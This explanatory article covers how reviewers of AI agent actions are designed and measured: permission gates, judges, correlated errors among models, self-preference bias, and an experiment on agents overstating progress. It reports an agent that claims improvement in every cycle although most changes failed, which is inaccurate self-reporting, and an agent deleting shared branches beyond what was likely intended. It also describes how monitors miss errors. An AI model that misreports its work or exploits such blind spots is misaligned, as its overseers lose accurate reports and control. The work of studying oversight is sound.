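# Independent review of AI agent actions: reviewers inside and outside the agent's loop

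## What it means to review an agent from inside or outside its loop

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. This can repeat for hundreds of steps without a person intervening. Agents make mistakes, so developers add reviewers to judge their actions or results. A reviewer can be a second model, an ordinary program, a person, or a fresh instance of the same model with different instructions.

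Some reviewers work inside the agent's run and send the agent back when something looks wrong. Others run separately, on their own schedule, and look at the results without asking the agent about them. A third kind acts only when someone gets worried and calls it in. The choice matters mostly because it affects how much the reviewer relies on the agent for information, since the agent is the most convenient source on what it did and why.

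### One request, step by step

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example adapted from a log of internal incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

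Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out the cycle behind a run like this. Applied to the branches, with a few invented details, it goes as follows:

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request that the software run something. Here it is the command that lists remote branches. The software runs it and feeds the list back to the model.
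3. The model picks out the branches that match a pattern, say every name that starts with "feature/", and requests their deletion.
4. The software runs the delete and feeds back the output.
5. The model writes a message with no tool call in it, perhaps "I removed 14 old branches", and the loop ends.

OpenAI's Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the agent appends the output of each tool call to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) express the cycle in symbols in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*. The agent draws each action *a* from a policy π(*a* | *g*, *h*, *m*), where *g* is the goal, *h* the history of the run so far and *m* any longer-term memory. The result of the action goes into *h* or *m* and helps determine the next action.

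If the user meant local branches, the model made its mistake at step 2, when it took "branches" to mean the ones on the server. Nothing later in the run contradicts that interpretation. The list command worked, the pattern matched, the deletion succeeded, and the closing message is accurate, if incomplete. The transcript (the record of user messages, the agent's text and reasoning, its tool calls and their results) therefore appears to show a successful run. The error was in the framing, which is the agent's account of what the task is, what the user has permitted, what is real and what counts as success.

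Chen and colleagues distinguish recording an observation from verifying an outcome. "Fourteen branches deleted" is an observation. Verifying the outcome means checking whether those were the branches the user wanted deleted, which takes different evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks for computer-using agents and robots and found that only 3 explicitly test verification.

### Where a reviewer could step in

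A reviewer could read the plan before the delete and ask whether the user meant the server. Software can also hold the delete call before it runs. Anthropic's development kit lets programmers attach hooks, small pieces of code that intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. After a denial, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

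After the delete has run, a reviewer could inspect the repository to see which branches existed yesterday, which exist now, and whether any of the missing ones held work that nobody had merged into the main code. Facts like these, which anyone can check without the transcript, are the world state. A user alarmed to read "I removed 14 old branches" could also ask a colleague or another model to find out what happened.

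Working programmers already spread out their checking like this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found them setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. For the branches, a limit set beforehand would have taken the least effort, because a rule against deleting anything on the server needs no judgment at the moment of deletion.

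### In-loop, out-of-loop and human-triggered review

In-loop review is a step in the agent's own run, and its verdict shapes what the agent does next. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a feature of this kind in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user types a completion condition, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent starts another turn with the model's reason as guidance. The model calls no tools, so it can judge only what the agent has already brought into the conversation. Given the condition "no old branches remain", it would read the output of the delete command and have little reason to answer no.

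Out-of-loop review is done by a separate process that the agent does not start or supply with evidence. One example is a nightly script that compares the server's branches with the previous day's backup. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) proposes another example, an evaluator for long-running agents. The evaluator runs on its own schedule and reads databases, version history and web analytics with its own tools. If the real-world figures have not changed and it finds no valid evidence of work, it leaves a rejection file that the agent has to read at the start of its next cycle.

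Human-triggered review is review that a person asked for, whoever does the reviewing. The alarmed user's second model is an example. A pop-up for approving the delete is in-loop review with the user as the reviewer, because the software triggers it in the middle of the run and the user's answer determines the next step.

The meaning of "out-of-band" varies a good deal, so readers have to check which sense a writer intends. Park and Choi use "in-band" for an evaluator that reads the transcript and "out-of-band" for a separate one that reads the world state. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, call their system out-of-band because it sits outside the agent's reasoning, even though every tool call must pass through it and be permitted, denied or deferred before taking effect. In the Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02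 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, out-of-band approval is one of the stricter kinds of sign-off for risky operations.

"Human in the loop" is a separate idea. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term broadly, for people who take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define it more narrowly. They consider a person in the loop (a "gate") if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop (a "switch") if the process runs by default and the person can step in to change it.

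Both definitions of "in the loop" describe a person's role but don't specify what the person looks at before deciding. A user who approves the deletion after reading the agent's one-line summary is in the loop by either definition. Baum and Laux note that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form a judgment independently of the system or through it.

### Properties that come apart

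"In-loop" and "out-of-loop" are shorthand for several design choices: when the reviewer acts, what it reads, whether it runs on the same model as the agent, who starts it, and whether it can comment, block or reopen the work. Designers can set most of these independently. For example, in the monitoring system in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a developer decides separately for each monitor whether an operation waits for the monitor's verdict, how long the deadline is and which fields it receives. Filtering those fields can remove evidence the monitor needs.

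The most important distinction is between when a reviewer checks an action and what evidence it sees. A permission gate must approve an action before it runs, so Anthropic's gate for Claude Code would have to approve the branch deletion first. But this gate reads only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot lead the gate to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. In the branch example, the gate would see "clean up old branches", a command that lists remote branches and a command that deletes some of them, but no remark from the agent that they are stale and safe to remove.

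So a reviewer can sit inside the agent's loop and still work from different evidence than the agent does, though that evidence is not necessarily better. The gate cannot check whether the branches hold unmerged work. It also cannot tell whether an identifier that the user never mentioned came from a real query or the agent made it up, a limitation that Anthropic accepts.

AWS gives nearly the opposite advice for human approvers, recommending that they see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. It argues that approval is a formality when the approver sees only the proposed action. Anthropic is trying to keep the agent from persuading its reviewer, while AWS is trying to keep people from approving actions they know too little about. A design that reduces one risk can easily increase the other.

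A reviewer can also gather evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary language-model judge as ŷ = *J*(*x*, *C*), where the verdict ŷ depends on the thing being judged, *x*, and the context supplied to the judge, *C*. If the decisive fact is the current state of a database and the log omits it, such a judge cannot find it. The survey's alternative is a judge that runs checks before giving a verdict, by opening files, querying the current state or rerunning a step.

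A reviewer can run as a separate process and still use the same model as the agent. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) wrapped a control loop around an agent that was trying to improve a wildfire simulation. A monitoring program launches the agent, waits for complete result files and sends a summary to a judge. Both the agent and the judge run on GPT-5.5. The judge's advantage comes from its position outside the agent's loop. It did not produce the candidate it reviews, and the control loop can act after the agent has stopped, when an instruction in the agent's prompt can no longer take effect.

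In one run, the judge rejected the candidate with the best overall score because it did badly in boreal forests. In another, the loop blocked the agent from stopping and made it keep working. These are single runs, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often it does. Researchers can separately measure whether reviewers tend to miss the same items as the agent (correlated errors).

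*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways a review can start. Rules written in advance require one for certain actions, and an orchestrator, the component that coordinates several agents, can call for one when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. In OpenAI's Codex, the working agent requests the review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that rules on actions outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the working agent may act freely. The working agent asks for this ruling when it reaches the boundary, and the reviewer never sees what happens inside.

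Reviewers also differ in their power over the agent. An agent can carry on regardless if its reviewer can only comment, but a reviewer that can overrule the agent will sometimes overrule a correct decision. In the experiments in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), an explicit menu of actions stopped one of two reviewing models from making correct decisions wrong, but that model then declined useful interventions too.

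### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks or flags. Engineers usually call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them bad, and the reviewer blocks 8 of the bad ones and 4 of the acceptable ones. Its miss rate is 20% (2 of 10), and its false-alarm rate is 4.4% (4 of 90). Its recall, the share of bad actions it caught, is 100% minus the miss rate, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its blocks that were correct, is 67% (8 of 12).

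Precision depends heavily on how common bad actions are. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 actions, again with 10 bad ones, it still catches 8. But it also wrongly flags 4.4% of the 990 good actions, which is 44 false alarms, and precision falls to 15%. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a reviewer that approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

All of these figures depend on someone knowing which 10 actions were bad. Labelling the branch deletion correctly requires the user, who knows what "old branches" meant. A labeller who reads only the transcript may well mark the deletion as acceptable, and a reviewer that allowed it would then be counted as correct.

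### Whether the mistake carries over

A reviewer that reads the whole transcript gets the same history *h* that the agent acted on, including the misreading. Park and Choi describe such an evaluator as "trapped inside the narrative the agent constructs". Srinivasan and Paragiri make a related argument against letting an agent judge its own candidates, since its assessment shares the bias that caused the problem.

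A reviewer that reads the transcript may not always repeat the agent's mistake, because the transcript also contains the user's words. A careful reader could notice that "clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server. Park and Choi accept that reading the transcript is enough when it contains the proof, as when a test suite runs and passes. Checking the world state isn't always enough either. A reviewer that looked only at the repository would find 14 branches missing but couldn't tell whether the user had wanted that. To judge the deletion, a reviewer needs some account of what the user asked for, and in most designs the agent's account comes with it. Does a reviewer that reads the agent's account repeat the agent's mistake or catch it?

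## Whether separate reviewers make the same mistakes

A reviewer can repeat an agent's mistake without reading the agent's account if both find the same things difficult. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voting routine picks the majority answer. Safety-critical systems used variants with two separately written programs, including the slat and flap controls on the Airbus A310 and Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

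The case for the technique depends on programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, they will both fail on one input in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs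 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 shared failures. The actual count is roughly 100 standard deviations higher.

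Being taught in the same classroom doesn't explain the shared failures, because they also occurred between programs written in different states. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one written in California failed on all 323 of those. By chance, the two would be expected to share fewer than one failure.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by computing the angle they form. Points on a line form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is the vertex, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers share faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or because ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the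 common ones. They did not think the specification was to blame.

The result annoyed supporters of the technique, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. They called the experiment casual programming by a class on a small problem, argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said that UCLA's own experiment had come out differently. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. It counted identical faults in the code, but a voting system fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults are very different. UCLA's specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

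The reply is partisan, but it cites a replication that is harder to dismiss. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics were right that programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence about large industrial systems. Knight and Leveson had already written that their result might not extend to other programs.

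They also never claimed that extra versions are useless. In their data, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. This was a large improvement, but the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001 if the versions had failed independently. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence and that nobody has good enough grounds to assume it. The question is relevant again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification.

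### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses a share *m*₁ of bad actions and another misses a share *m*₂. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same actions. The share of bad actions that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss if they are independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, the covariance of the two reviewers' scores is P(both miss) − *m*₁*m*₂, and each score has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Substituting these into the definition and solving for P(both miss) gives the formula.

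If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad actions and their misses are independent, 4% of bad actions get past both. If their misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, 12% get past both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12). The second reviewer is still worth having, because one reviewer alone would let through 20%, but it catches only 40% of what the first one missed, instead of 80%.

Correlation does more relative damage when the reviewers are good:

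| Miss rate of each reviewer | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 | Both miss, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

If two reviewers each miss 1% of bad actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about fifty times as many bad actions get past both as would if their misses were independent. When the miss rates differ, *r* can also be well below 1 even if one reviewer misses everything the other misses. For example, *r* is only about 0.59 for the Virginia program and the California program that failed on all the same inputs as the Virginia program and on others.

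A bad action gets through if the agent proposes it and the reviewer accepts it, so the relevant miss rate is the reviewer's rate on that agent's errors. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors in general could catch far fewer of those made by a model similar to itself.

### Language models that err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even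 when their companies and architectures differed.

These percentages cannot be used as *r* in the formula, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong. But they do show how a reviewer can approve an error. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

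Comparing the errors of accurate models takes some care. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) keeps this form but changes what counts as agreement. Its measure, CAPA, multiplies the probabilities the two models give to each answer option and adds up the products, so two models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing. The chance level is the agreement expected from independent models that give the correct option the same average probability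 as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the two models agree no more than their accuracy implies.

Goel and colleagues then had 9 models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, since good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show what would happen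 if someone made a judge less similar without making it worse.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in 400 pairs with reference labels. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This correlation is between right-or-wrong scores, so the formula applies. With an error rate of 8% and *r* = 0.56, it gives a joint error rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.64% under independence. The ratio of these rates is close to the measured 7.7. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the judges were less accurate (71%) and the correlation was 0.60.

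Choosing a second reviewer from a different company made little difference to shared errors here. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. By majority vote, a panel of six frontier and five small models reached 91.5%, better than the six frontier models alone (90.0%) but worse than a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). On the safety pairs, the mixed panel did best. Adding weaker reviewers that make different mistakes can therefore help, but not reliably.

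Some evidence from agent work, however, suggests that separate reviewers make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

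This probably conflicts with the other results less than it seems to. A strict reviewer errs by rejecting acceptable work and a permissive one by approving bad work, so their errors can hardly fall on the same items. Pairing them may well be a good idea. But a developer adding a second reviewer needs to know how often two permissive reviewers miss the same bad action, and an overlap figure that combines misses with false alarms doesn't measure that.

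### Judges and their own answers

The reviewer most similar to an agent is the agent's own model. Researchers have long suspected that models favour their own output, but a model acting as judge may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer baseline, using questions that the judge got wrong. It compares how often the judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

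*Verification Mirage* (2026) made a similar comparison with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the others' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

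Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by about 8%, although they had expected it to rise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which judges also favoured models from their own family, including one study that adjusted for the quality of the answers. The paper itself varies the judge's family for that reason.

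By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation when judges scored selections instead of written text. When the selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, whether or not the label was true.

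These findings could be reconciled if much of the bias in the other studies comes from the content of the answers, which selections mostly lack. Style may also contribute, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. For the medical images, a simpler explanation is that a model that misreads an image once will probably misread it again. This is the Knight and Leveson problem with one programmer writing both versions, and it is a concern for any AI code reviewer that uses the same model as the code's author.

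### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't check its answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these causes by planting the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message, then having the model continue from there. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui writes the wrong answer, 3, into the model's reply. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer.

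If a model corrects the 3 in the user's message but lets it stand in its own reply, it clearly knows the sum. Its failure must come from where the error appears in the conversation. Tsui measures the effect like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering the right answer falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. If the rate falls from 80% to 28%, the blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, tested on problems from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

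Tsui traces this to ordinary training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training includes a lot of backtracking, had little or no blind spot. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current agents, since most of them run on reasoning models.

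Tsui's result also does not quite measure the effect of authorship, because the models had not made the planted errors. Tsui claims only that it matters whether the text appears in the user's turn or the model's. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected were moved into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have caught those all along. The remaining 90% or so may be errors that the models cannot recognise wherever they appear.

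*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) ran a test closer to agent review on ten models, including reasoning models such as GPT-5. A model wrote a code patch and then rated whether the patch was correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared in the user's message. The paper scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so one turn after writing the patch, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn.

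More reasoning made no consistent difference. In one setting, a model reviewing in its own conversation was five times as likely to approve a patch it had written under the influence of malicious instructions planted in the code. But telling a model in a new conversation that it was the author barely changed its ratings. Developers could easily miss this, because the same-conversation format also scored 0.99 when the patches came from another model.

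An in-loop reviewer that continues the agent's conversation is therefore a poor design, and starting a new conversation is an easy improvement. Doing so won't help with gaps in the model's knowledge. The models in *Verification Mirage* reviewed answers in a fresh context, without an author's name, and still favoured their own wrong answers.

### Reviewers with restricted information

If two reviewers run on similar models, a designer can still try to make them differ by giving them different evidence. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system built this way. An agent called the Composer drafts a document from a set of sources. A second agent, the Corroborator, compares the draft with those sources and returns it if any claim lacks support. Drafts that pass go to a third agent, the Critic, which sees the assignment and the draft but not the sources, and scores the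 draft from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, typically 85, the draft goes back to the Composer with comments.

The Critic has no tool for retrieving the sources, so the restriction doesn't depend on it following an instruction. Waites reasons that a reviewer who knows the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. Anthropic withholds the agent's own text from its permission gate because of a similar worry that the text could lead a reviewer to accept something it shouldn't.

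Across 474 small projects, 69% of which were completed, the Corroborator gave 733 verdicts and marked 381 drafts (52%) as "fabricated", meaning that at least one claim lacked support. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last. Waites also describes a project that was impossible because it asked for a summary of a literature review but the only source was a raw list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. It later submitted a plain bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28, and then a refusal with four alternative proposals, which scored 85.

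These numbers don't measure how well the system reviewed. Nobody labelled the 733 drafts independently, so the Corroborator's miss rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The nearly even split between verdicts, which Waites takes as a sign of genuine quality control, could also come from choosing verdicts at random. The rising scores come from the same Critic whose comments the Composer was trying to satisfy. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so they may share errors of the kind Hossain and colleagues measured. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

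The restriction also means that a Critic without sources cannot catch a false claim that is clear and well argued, so the system effectively has one reviewer for that kind of error. Withholding evidence may lower the correlation between two reviewers while raising the miss rate of one, and the formula shows that together they can then miss either fewer errors or more.

Waites did not compare the restricted reviewers with unrestricted ones. The paper leaves to future work comparisons with a single agent that does every job and with agents that are only instructed to avoid certain documents. Measuring the effect of the restriction itself would require giving the same drafts to a reviewer with the sources and a reviewer without them, then checking both reviewers' findings against known errors in the drafts.

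## An experiment that changed only what the evaluator could see

Park and Choi, unlike Waites, compared reviewers that had different evidence about an agent's attempts to improve a website. They kept the agent, its tools and its task the same, and changed only the evidence used in each decision to accept or reject its work. They were looking for what they call a "progress mirage", in which the agent's own record shows steady improvement while the real-world figures stay flat or fall. They concluded that a better judge won't fix this if it cannot see those figures.

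### A website with simulated visitors

The agent had to get more visitors to sign up for a web service. It could edit the landing page, the registration steps and the marketing copy. No test suite can show whether such an edit is right, because its value depends on how visitors react.

A program stood in for the visitors. After each edit, it measured four features of the site: whether there was a clear call to action (such as a "Sign up" button), the size of the page, the number of registration steps and the length of the copy. It weighted these features and converted the total into a probability of signing up, using a logistic function:

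P(signup) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄))

Here the *x*s are the four features, the *w*s are their weights and *b* is a constant. The program applied this probability to a fixed group of simulated visitors and counted the signups. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run so that a harmful edit could not look like an improvement by chance.

The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. They shared only the site's files, which the simulator could read but not change. Before each run, the software running the experiment confirmed that it could fetch a secret string from the simulator and that the agent could not, even with the exact network address. It also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it. The agent could therefore raise the signup count only by changing the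 site.

### Three ways to accept a change

Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. After a rejection, the software restored the previous version and passed the reason to the agent for its next attempt. Park and Choi did three runs with each of three evaluators, 54 cycles in all, while a separate monitor recorded how each proposal affected signups.

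With self-judgment, a change went live if the agent had edited the files and explained why. The agent always did both, so this evaluator accepted every change.

The judge was a separate model, stronger than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the differences from the live version and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that might bloat the page. It could not see the signup count.

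The outside evaluator was a program that read the signup count and accepted a change only if the count had gone up. It also sent the agent the new count and the difference from the previous one.

All three evaluators gave verdicts at the same point in the cycle, and those verdicts all affected what the agent did next. The experiment therefore tests the effect of what a reviewer reads, and provides little evidence about when a reviewer should act or who should start the review.

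### Results

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its proposals failed to raise signups. That share was the same under each evaluator, at 10 of 18 proposals. The counts below are calculated from the rates Park and Choi report. The signup figures are averages over three runs that started from about 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Useless or harmful changes accepted (of 10) | Improvements accepted (of 8) | Highest signups | Final signups |
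|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 | 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 4 | 5 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 0 | 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Under self-judgment, the site lost 19% of its signups between its best state and the end of the run. In the first of these runs, the agent removed two unnecessary steps before registration, which raised signups from 33 to 47. It then rewrote the landing page with a clear call to action, which raised them to 95, and dropped a verification step, which raised them to 104. After that, it added copy about other customers above the button, an email field on the landing page and a named testimonial. All three are standard advice for selling online, but each lowered signups, which ended at 91.

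The judge did better than self-judgment but still made many errors. Of the nine changes it accepted, four (44%) lowered signups. Its miss rate was 40% (4 of 10), and its false-alarm rate was 38% (3 of 8). With only 18 changes in total, a judge that accepted nine at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

The judge gave sensible reasons for its decisions. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the design looked clean and easy to use, and signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it thought they had broken some links, but those rewrites raised signups by 15 and 16.

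### Two controls

If the judge failed because it lacked evidence, it should succeed when it has the evidence. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which the site had to meet five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three registration steps, and 40 to 80 words of copy. Every evaluator knew the requirements and could check them in the files.

The judge made no errors on this task. It accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the cosmetic edits that the agent kept proposing after meeting all five requirements. When the agent judged its own changes, it still accepted all of them, and half achieved nothing. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless. That figure fell to zero once Park and Choi stopped truncating the judge's input and showed it the differences between versions,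 so here too the judge's performance depended on what it could read.

This control shows that the judge was competent, but it changes how hard the task is as well as where the evidence is. Counting form fields is much easier than predicting how people will react to a testimonial, even for a reviewer with plenty of information.

Park and Choi used the other control to test why the outside evaluator helped, since it both blocked harmful changes and gave the agent real figures to work from. In three more runs, they removed the figures and told the agent only whether each change had passed. Final signups averaged 110.0 without the figures (122, 104 and 104) and 113.0 with them (130, 117 and 92). So most of the benefit probably came from blocking bad changes, although three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the figures.

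### How much of the advantage is built in

The outside evaluator accepted a change exactly when signups rose, and Park and Choi scored all the evaluators by whether signups rose. By that standard, it could not make a mistake or let the site get worse. Park and Choi acknowledge this and do not present its zero error rate as a finding. They base their case on the errors of the judge and of self-judgment, which the design did not fix in advance, and on the task with written requirements, where the results could have contradicted them.

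This is a fair reply, but the size of the judge's errors also depends on weights that Park and Choi chose. If the simulated visitors had liked testimonials, the judge would have been right more often. Park and Choi therefore make claims only about the gap's existence and direction. They found the same ranking of evaluators in three versions of the experiment and plan to vary the weights in a larger study.

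They also changed how they counted errors. Their draft registration counted only accepted changes that left signups exactly the same. This left out harmful changes, so all three evaluators scored zero errors. They widened the definition to include accepted changes that reduced signups, and disclosed the change. The new definition is clearly better, but they had not frozen the registration before the pilot, so the hypothesis tests are exploratory.

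The signup count is an imperfect measure of success. The judge was marked wrong for rejecting three improvements, but one of them was the removal of email verification, which added 7 signups. The judge objected that this would inflate the total with unverified users, and many product managers would agree. Without that case, the judge rejected 2 of 7 improvements. Park and Choi accept that an evaluator tied to a narrow measure can reward the wrong thing, just as a self-judging agent can.

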